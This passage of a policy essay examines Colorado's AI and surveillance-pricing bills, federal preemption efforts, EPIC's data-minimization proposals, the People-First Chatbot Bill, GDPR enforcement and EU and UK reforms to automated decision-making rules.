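The AI law covers some prices. If software produces a rent or loan rate so high that it effectively shuts a person out, the company must provide an explanation. The law doesn't cover grocery prices, but another bill, HB26-1210, would have. It would have banned both surveillance pricing and surveillance wage-setting, according to *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary of the session for legislators.

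Schroeder testified for the bill in a House committee on 12 March 2026. She said that "Coloradans reasonably expect to pay the same prices as their neighbors for products", that they also expect fair pay, and that they do not expect companies to use their data to empty their wallets more efficiently (EPIC, 2026). She and Keegan had similarly appealed to people's expectations in 2019.

The Colorado General Assembly's hearing record, *Bill Summary For HB26-1210* (2026), lists 33 witnesses in favour of the bill, including drivers, unions and consumer groups. Nine witnesses opposed it, all representing business or technology associations. The committee approved the bill by seven votes to six.

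In April Schroeder and three colleagues signed a letter to a Senate committee in support of the bill. In it, EPIC (2026) illustrates how a discount can disguise surveillance pricing. A shop could charge some people $5.99 for a six-pack and others $7.99, which many would consider unfair. Or it could get people to pay the same two prices by raising the price to $7.99 for everyone and sending a $2 coupon only to customers who would otherwise not buy.

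The bill therefore exempted free tenth coffees, loyalty discounts, offers meant to keep unhappy customers, and reductions given equally to all veterans. It did not let shops use personal data to send secret, individual coupons like the one for the six-pack.

The bill would have barred employers from using personal data unrelated to the job to set pay. Employers that used automated systems in pay decisions would have had to publish procedures for checking the data, and workers could have asked which data was considered and challenged errors. The letter praised the bill's private right of action. It cited an Illinois biometric data law under which private lawsuits had forced the face recognition company Clearview AI to stop selling its system to private companies.

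The letter is stronger on how surveillance pricing works than on how common it is. It cites an investigation of Instacart, a grocery delivery platform whose price experiments might cost an average customer $1,200 a year. Different prices in an experiment don't by themselves show that the company used personal data to set them. The letter also cites a survey in which Denver-area drivers earned an average of $5.49 an hour after expenses in 2022, but the figure doesn't show how much individual wage-setting contributed to that very low pay.

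NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, told the House committee that the bill's definitions would cover ordinary pricing software and almost anything a business knows about its customers. It objected to penalties of up to $10,000 per transaction and said private lawsuits would punish ambiguous conduct. It accepted that some uses of data are predatory, such as charging a person with diabetes more for medical supplies, and wanted a law limited to such cases.

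Polis vetoed the bill on 2 June. According to EPIC's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026), he reasoned that it was too broad and would have prohibited discounts that people know and enjoy. EPIC replied that this "just isn’t true" because the bill exempted a long list of discounts.

The exemptions answer part of the objection by protecting punch cards and senior discounts, but EPIC still wanted to stop some of the individual coupons that NetChoice was defending. Some shoppers would pay more as a result. If the shop in the six-pack example had to choose one price and settled on $6.99, the customer with the coupon would pay a dollar more and the other customer a dollar less. EPIC's case is stronger where companies use data to find people who can't easily refuse, such as a sick customer or a driver who needs money that day. NetChoice's narrower law would cover some of those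 cases, but enforcing it would require proving how a secret system had treated each person.

EPIC has urged the legislature to pass the bill again. A new governor would decide on it, because Polis leaves office in January 2027.

### Pressure from Washington

Federal action could make much of this state legislation irrelevant. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Polis supported it, but 40 attorneys general, including Weiser, opposed it, by EPIC's count. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

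In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 act, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. The suit relies on the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and it mainly challenges the rules on algorithmic discrimination. The act's definition of discrimination excluded systems that widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity, which probably made it easier to challenge on equal protection grounds. EPIC pointed out that the 2026 law removes many of the disputed provisions, so some or all of the claims may no longer matter.

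The suit has already led Weiser to agree to pause enforcement, and the court ordered him not to take action over violations that occur before it rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, or in the 14 days after the ruling. The order also covers the replacement law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in early October. If the suspension continues into January, the warehouse company could ignore the applicant's request for a review without facing state action.

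In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considered unduly burdensome and to set one national standard. States would keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection. The framework can't override state laws unless Congress acts on it. EPIC has criticised the administration's attempts to preempt state laws, describing the Colorado act as a prime target, and supports states' power to protect their residents from harms caused by technology.

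There is a serious case for a single rule. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), the Keegan who wrote about the FTC with Schroeder, compares Colorado's law with California rules that start on the same day. California's rules apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment, while Colorado's law applies if software materially influences the decision. The same hiring tool could therefore fall under Colorado's law but not California's rules. An employer that recruits in both states has to understand two sets of definitions, notices and exceptions, and more states may add their own.

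Weiser, too, would prefer national leadership and called state action "second best", but he said that Congress had shown itself unable to lead on technology. His objection is strongest against the moratorium, which would have stopped states from acting without creating a federal rule. A national law with rights to notice, correction and human review, by contrast, would help applicants in states that have no such law. Congress could also let states go further, as federal health privacy law does. Colorado could then keep any stronger protections, though employers would still have to check the rules in each state.

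## Data-protection law as a way to regulate AI

Colorado's laws govern what a company does with a score. Data-protection law can apply earlier, when the company collects personal data or trains a model on it, and it applies whether or not anyone calls the software AI. Congress has never passed a general data-protection law. Schroeder and EPIC have pressed for one while defending Europe's existing laws.

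### EPIC's test

Data minimization is the core of EPIC's approach. EPIC's unsigned page *Data Minimization* would limit organisations to collecting, using and transferring only the personal data that is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide or maintain something the person requested. When the FTC began to consider a privacy rule in 2022, EPIC proposed a slightly different version, which compares the data with the primary purpose for which the company collected it and with what consumers expect in that context.

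A firm that scrapes the web to train AI has no customer who requested anything, so under the first version it could hardly collect any personal data. Under the second, it could say that training was its primary purpose from the start, but it would also have to show that people who post holiday photographs expect them to be used this way, which is much harder.

Most American state privacy laws rely on disclosure rather than data minimization. They limit a company to the data it needs for its purposes "as disclosed to the consumer", so it can collect more by adding a purpose to its privacy policy. EPIC gives the example of a passenger who books a ride to a doctor's office. She expects the app to use her location to send a driver, not to sell the fact of her visit to a data broker. A disclosure law permits the sale if the privacy policy mentions it, but a minimization rule forbids it regardless.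 By EPIC's count, only two of the 19 states with general privacy laws, California and Maryland, had meaningful minimization rules.

Consent has a similar weakness. EPIC told a House working group in April 2025 that people who must accept the terms or go without the service have no meaningful choice. But consent can be combined with limits on data. Under the GDPR, consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and a company that has it must still limit itself to the data it needs for its purpose. California lets a company pursue an unexpected purpose if the consumer agrees, so its rule is less strict than EPIC's test.

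### One conversation, from collection to deletion

Suppose a man newly diagnosed with diabetes asks a meal-planning chatbot for a week of dinners. The company may collect information about his diagnosis, allergies and budget, because the plan depends on them. It may not copy his contacts or track his location.

Next the company wants to add the conversation to the training data for a new general-purpose model. The meal planner can plan his dinners without that, so EPIC's test would forbid it. California's regulations give a similar example of a company that collects data for cloud storage and then uses it to develop an unrelated facial recognition service. The case is harder if the company uses his conversation to stop the meal planner from recommending sugary breakfasts, because this might count as maintaining the service he asked for.

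The test also restricts use. The company can use his diagnosis to choose recipes but can't sell it to an insurer. EPIC told the House group that companies should keep data only for as long as its purpose reasonably requires, with limited exceptions. As with the potter's address, deleting the conversation comes too late once a model has trained on it, so limiting training matters more than limiting storage.

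### The People-First Chatbot Bill

Some of these ideas appear in the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law that Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) drafted for EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. Schroeder is not a co-author.

Under the bill, the meal-planning company would need the man's consent to train on his conversation. It would have to ask separately and in plain language, make refusing as easy as agreeing, and give him the same price and service if he refused. If it knew or should have known that he was under 18, it could not train on the conversation. It could not sell the conversation or use it to choose his advertisements. The company could keep the conversation for no more than five years unless the law required otherwise. It could use data from elsewhere, such as his shopping history, to shape its answers only if he consented and his request made the data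 necessary.

This is looser than EPIC's general test. The company may train on data it doesn't need if an adult agrees, and it may keep a week of dinner plans for five years. However, a court can apply a fixed five-year limit more easily than a standard of reasonable need.

The larger gap is that the bill's training rules don't cover data from the public web. The bill defines training as the use of "input data" to modify a model, and input data is what users give the chatbot. Its definition of personal data also leaves out most information on unrestricted websites, so these rules would not help the potter. The definition of training excludes changes that address identified risks to users, so a company could use conversations without consent to make its chatbot safer. This exception is sensible, but a company could interpret it too broadly.

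The groups released the model in January 2026, and Fairplay counted seven states where legislators had introduced it by July. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar then sponsored a federal version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) adds a right to have conversations deleted. It also lets people sue over privacy violations for their actual losses or up to $10,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

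### Whether developers need so much data

Developers' lawyers make the most direct objection. D. Reed Freeman Jr., a privacy lawyer, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Voracious Appetite for Data Imperils Key Privacy Principles* (2025) that a generative model needs an extraordinary amount of data. He says "You can't train" if a state lets companies use data only for the purpose for which consumers gave it.

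Schroeder replies in the same article that the industry's belief in "the more data, the better" may be wrong. She says a developer that doesn't curate its data will build its model on conspiracy theories, stolen information and badly written posts. This is a good argument for filtering but a weaker one for privacy, because an accurate, well-written account of someone's illness is high-quality training data and still personal. Developers also have a commercial reason to remove bad data even without a privacy law.

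Eduardo Ustaran, another privacy lawyer, cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that a good model can use far less data. The example is weak because DeepSeek saved mainly on computing. It reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, which is close to the roughly 15 trillion that Meta reported for Llama 3.1.

Ustaran's legal argument is better. He thinks developers can comply with minimization by showing that training requires the type of data they use. CIPL (2025), a policy centre with corporate members, similarly notes that the GDPR does not forbid large datasets where the purpose requires them. The result then depends on who defines the purpose. If the purpose is to build the most capable general model possible, a developer can call almost any text necessary. In the EPIC essay *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee*, Sherman (2025) objects that this reasoning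 takes the finished model as a given and leaves out the harm to privacy from making it.

EPIC's test avoids the problem by starting from what the person requested, but it forbids much of the training that developers do now. Freeman still overstates the conflict. Minimization restricts only personal data, and a developer can train on plenty of text that contains none. Removing personal details from billions of web pages is difficult, though, and a useful model must be able to give some facts about real people, such as who governs a country.

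Solove and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog propose a compromise in *The Great Scrape*. They argue that scraping violates nearly every principle of privacy law, but that a complete ban would damage search engines, journalism and research. They would require a legitimate basis for scraping, encourage scraping that serves the public interest, and restrict harmful or risky uses. This would let the law treat a search index differently from a face recognition database. It would also give regulators and courts a lot of discretion, and developers would surely argue that their models serve the public interest.

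### Comments to two federal bodies

EPIC has asked federal agencies to apply data minimization to AI without waiting for Congress. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), its June 2024 response to draft documents on generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), EPIC asked NIST to endorse minimization and purpose limits for the data that developers use to train, test and operate their systems. EPIC argued that indiscriminate collection makes false output more likely and can expose accurate but sensitive facts. Three of Schroeder's colleagues signed the comments. Her documented contribution is in the appendix, which reproduces the two "Generating Harms" reports she helped write and edit.

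NIST's guidance is voluntary, so a developer could ignore such a recommendation. EPIC argued that specific guidance would still help enforcement agencies, judges and legislators see where companies fall short.

The comment also shows that much of the problem lies outside privacy law. EPIC proposed seven changes to NIST's list of risks, and only one was about data privacy. The others concerned false statements, political violence, environmental damage near data centres, jobs, creative work and abusive content. EPIC also warned that watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated material, are unreliable because researchers at the University of Maryland had found ways to remove them and insert false ones.

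Data minimization would do little about most of these. A chatbot that invents a drug dose can injure someone even if its developer handled personal data perfectly. EPIC seems to accept this. It told the House group that a privacy law would be "a critical first step" in reducing harms from AI, and its chatbot bill adds other kinds of rules. The federal version would make a provider pay for injuries its chatbot causes even if the provider took all reasonable care.

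The second comment, in October 2025, responded to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, or OSTP (2025), which had asked which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" the development and use of AI. EPIC's *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* declined to answer, objected that the office had not asked which protections were missing, and urged it to withdraw the inquiry. EPIC compared AI with drugs and aircraft, which the government has long regulated for safety. It also argued that repealing rules punishes companies that spent money on compliance and rewards those that took shortcuts.

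That last argument is somewhat persuasive, but it would count against repealing any rule, including a bad one. The comment doesn't explain why particular regulations should stay. Business groups did answer the question. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, praised the office for asking and supported the administration's AI plan. If officials were going to review the rules anyway, EPIC might have done more good by defending the most important ones individually. The comment has no named author, though EPIC lists the announcement of it among Schroeder's posts.

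### Seven years of the GDPR

Europe already has the kind of law that EPIC wants, and its experience shows what such a law can do when authorities enforce it. Schroeder and Villegas Bravo reviewed the record of that law, the GDPR, in their signed essay *The Seven Year Itch* (2025). The GDPR makes it illegal for an organisation to use personal data unless it has one of six legal grounds. It protects anyone physically in the EU, including a Canadian tourist looking up restaurants in Paris, so it also binds American AI developers with EU users.

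Schroeder and Villegas Bravo counted at least 2,632 violations that led to enforcement and about €6.2 billion in fines by May 2025. The largest fine was €1.2 billion against Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States. They deny that regulators target American companies, saying these companies handle far more data and repeatedly break the rules. Their list of the ten largest fines omits the €530 million fine that Ireland imposed on the Chinese-owned TikTok in May 2025, which would have supported their argument.

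They acknowledge that enforcement is weak. The authority in the country where a company has its European base usually leads a case, and many technology companies chose Ireland, partly for its taxes. In the GDPR's first six months, Ireland received 1,928 complaints and issued no penalties. Nearly 86% of the cross-border complaints it handled in 2021 ended in an "amicable resolution". Enforcement still varies widely between countries. According to Compliance Week's *Seven years in, GDPR faces growing challenges from AI*, Germany issued 416 fines in a year and Spain 281, while a dozen countries issued fewer than ten each. Ireland issued few fines but had the largest total, at €652 million.

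Schroeder and Villegas Bravo cite data suggesting that as few as 1.3% of GDPR cases end in a fine, and they regard fines as the best incentive to comply. But a low rate can partly reflect minor or mistaken complaints, and authorities have powers besides fines. In March 2023, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and the order probably changed more than a fine years later would have.

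On compliance costs, the essay argues that many countries have copied the GDPR, so a company can build one system and use it almost everywhere. This is plausible for multinationals, but a small firm with customers in one country gains much less from a common standard, and the essay gives no figures on what such firms spend. Its remark that companies unable to innovate under basic protections "lack creativity" doesn't address this problem. EPIC was more accommodating when it told the House group that smaller organisations could be exempt from some duties. It wanted the threshold to depend on how much data a company handles, because a startup with no revenue can still collect a great deal.

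### Competition as an argument against privacy rules

In October 2025, Schroeder and Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, wrote about another source of pressure. Since 2021, Apple has made iPhone apps ask permission before they track users across other companies' apps and websites. Advertising companies complained to competition authorities, and in March 2025 the French authority fined Apple €150 million. The authority accepted that the privacy aim was legitimate but found the system needlessly complex, not neutral in how it presented the choice, and harder on other publishers than on Apple. One of its main objections was that publishers had to ask users twice, once for Apple and once to comply with privacy law.

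Butler and Schroeder (2025), in *Let's Not Get Competitive About Tracking Mobile Users*, reply that the second obligation comes from European and French law, not Apple. They add that Apple's own apps show no prompt because Apple's advertising system doesn't track people across other companies' services. They also point to American states that now require a one-click way to refuse tracking everywhere.

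They are right that a second prompt is a small burden compared with secret tracking. But the missing prompt doesn't settle the competition question. Apple sells advertising too, and the data from its own services becomes more valuable when outside tracking becomes harder. An authority could require Apple to ask equally strict questions about its own advertising without reducing users' choices. Italy's competition authority also fined Apple about €98 million in December 2025.

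The same problem could arise with AI. A company with hundreds of millions of chatbot users can ask them for permission to train on their conversations, while a new developer has few users to ask. A strict rule on scraping could therefore protect privacy but also strengthen the largest companies.

### The EU's proposals and the American letter

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR through its "Digital Omnibus", which it presented as simplification. The proposal would have confirmed that developers may rely on their "legitimate interests", one of the GDPR's six legal grounds, to train AI on personal data, subject to safeguards. It would also have narrowed the definition of personal data. According to the law firm Cooley's *GDPR at Eight*, the new test would have been whether the particular company could identify someone, not whether any third party could. The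 GDPR might then not have applied to a developer that held health records under code numbers, because only the hospital had the names.

In April 2026 EPIC and nine other American groups asked EU leaders not to weaken the EU's digital regulations. EPIC's *U.S. civil society groups call on the EU to protect digital regulations* (2026) argues that simplifying the rules has only encouraged more demands, because the Trump administration now cites simplification as proof that EU laws stifle innovation. The groups say they have heard the same arguments in American states. They also object to reported plans to remove transparency safeguards from the EU's AI Act and to exempt some high-risk products that contain AI. Schroeder's visible contribution is her statement in EPIC's announcement.

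The letter is more persuasive about the political pressure than about the proposals. Its signatories admit that they can't know the Commission's motives, and they ask the EU not to soften its laws at all, which is a stricter position than the one in the GDPR essay. Schroeder and Villegas Bravo had described earlier efforts to make national procedures more consistent without objecting to them, and some simplification could speed up enforcement.

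In May 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, published a draft that dropped the new definition of personal data. Cooley attributes this to opposition, including a joint opinion from the EU's data protection bodies, and there is no evidence that the American letter contributed. EPIC joined a second coalition letter in June. In *Council of the EU Must Prevent GDPR Changes From Eroding Privacy Rights* (2026), EPIC warned that the remaining proposals could still weaken access rights, complaints and accountability for automated decisions.

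### The margin of error in Britain

Britain has already loosened its version of the GDPR. The old rule prohibited fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with narrow exceptions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law has generally allowed such decisions since 5 February 2026, with safeguards such as a right to challenge the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, then drafted guidance on the new rules and took comments until 29 May (ICO, 2026).

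EPIC's account of its response to the draft guidance, published on 2 June, is unsigned but appears among Schroeder's posts (EPIC, 2026). The guidance accepts that profiling will always have some margin of error. EPIC asked what margin is acceptable when a machine makes a life-changing decision, and whether it would be acceptable for one person, or two, to be wrongly jailed, refused work or denied housing.

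This is hard to answer, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions about public housing and gets 2% of them, or 2,000, wrong. If half of those errors are wrongful refusals, 1,000 people are denied homes they should have had. If one in five of them challenges the decision and every challenge succeeds, 200 get a remedy and the other 800 do not.

Errors can also be concentrated in one group, which the average doesn't show. Suppose 10,000 of the applicants have foreign documents that the software reads badly, and it gets 8% of their cases wrong. That group would have 800 of the 2,000 errors, and the error rate for everyone else would be about 1.3%.

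But the housing office has to decide these cases with or without the software. If its staff would have got 4% of them wrong, the software halves the number of errors, and rejecting it would mean 2,000 more wrong decisions. EPIC's question can't be answered without this comparison, and a standard of no errors would rule out human officials too. EPIC acknowledges that people are biased and make mistakes, but replies that a person can explain the decision and take responsibility for it, which a system built on generative AI can't do in the same way. This is a reason to require explanations and clear liability, and perhaps to accept a somewhat higher error rate in return, but it doesn't show that the software is less accurate.

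EPIC is more convincing on the burden of challenging a decision. The applicant has to find the right procedure, gather evidence and wait, possibly without housing or food. Some mistakes can't be undone, as when an employer has already given the job to someone else. A right to challenge therefore protects people less than it appears to, and the 200 successful applicants in the example might still have spent months without a home.

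EPIC also fears that an employer could avoid the rules by having a person press a button to approve whatever the software recommends. The rules apply when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement", so pressing a button arguably wouldn't be enough to avoid them. Much depends on how the regulator defines "meaningful" and what records it requires companies to keep. Colorado's test is broader because it covers software that materially influences a human decision.

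Finally, EPIC says nobody should use automated decision-making on children for any purpose. The draft had set conditions for using children's data to influence their behaviour, and EPIC's objection to manipulating them is strong. But a total ban would go much further and could stop a council from automatically awarding free school meals to children who qualify. The regulator must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected later in the year.
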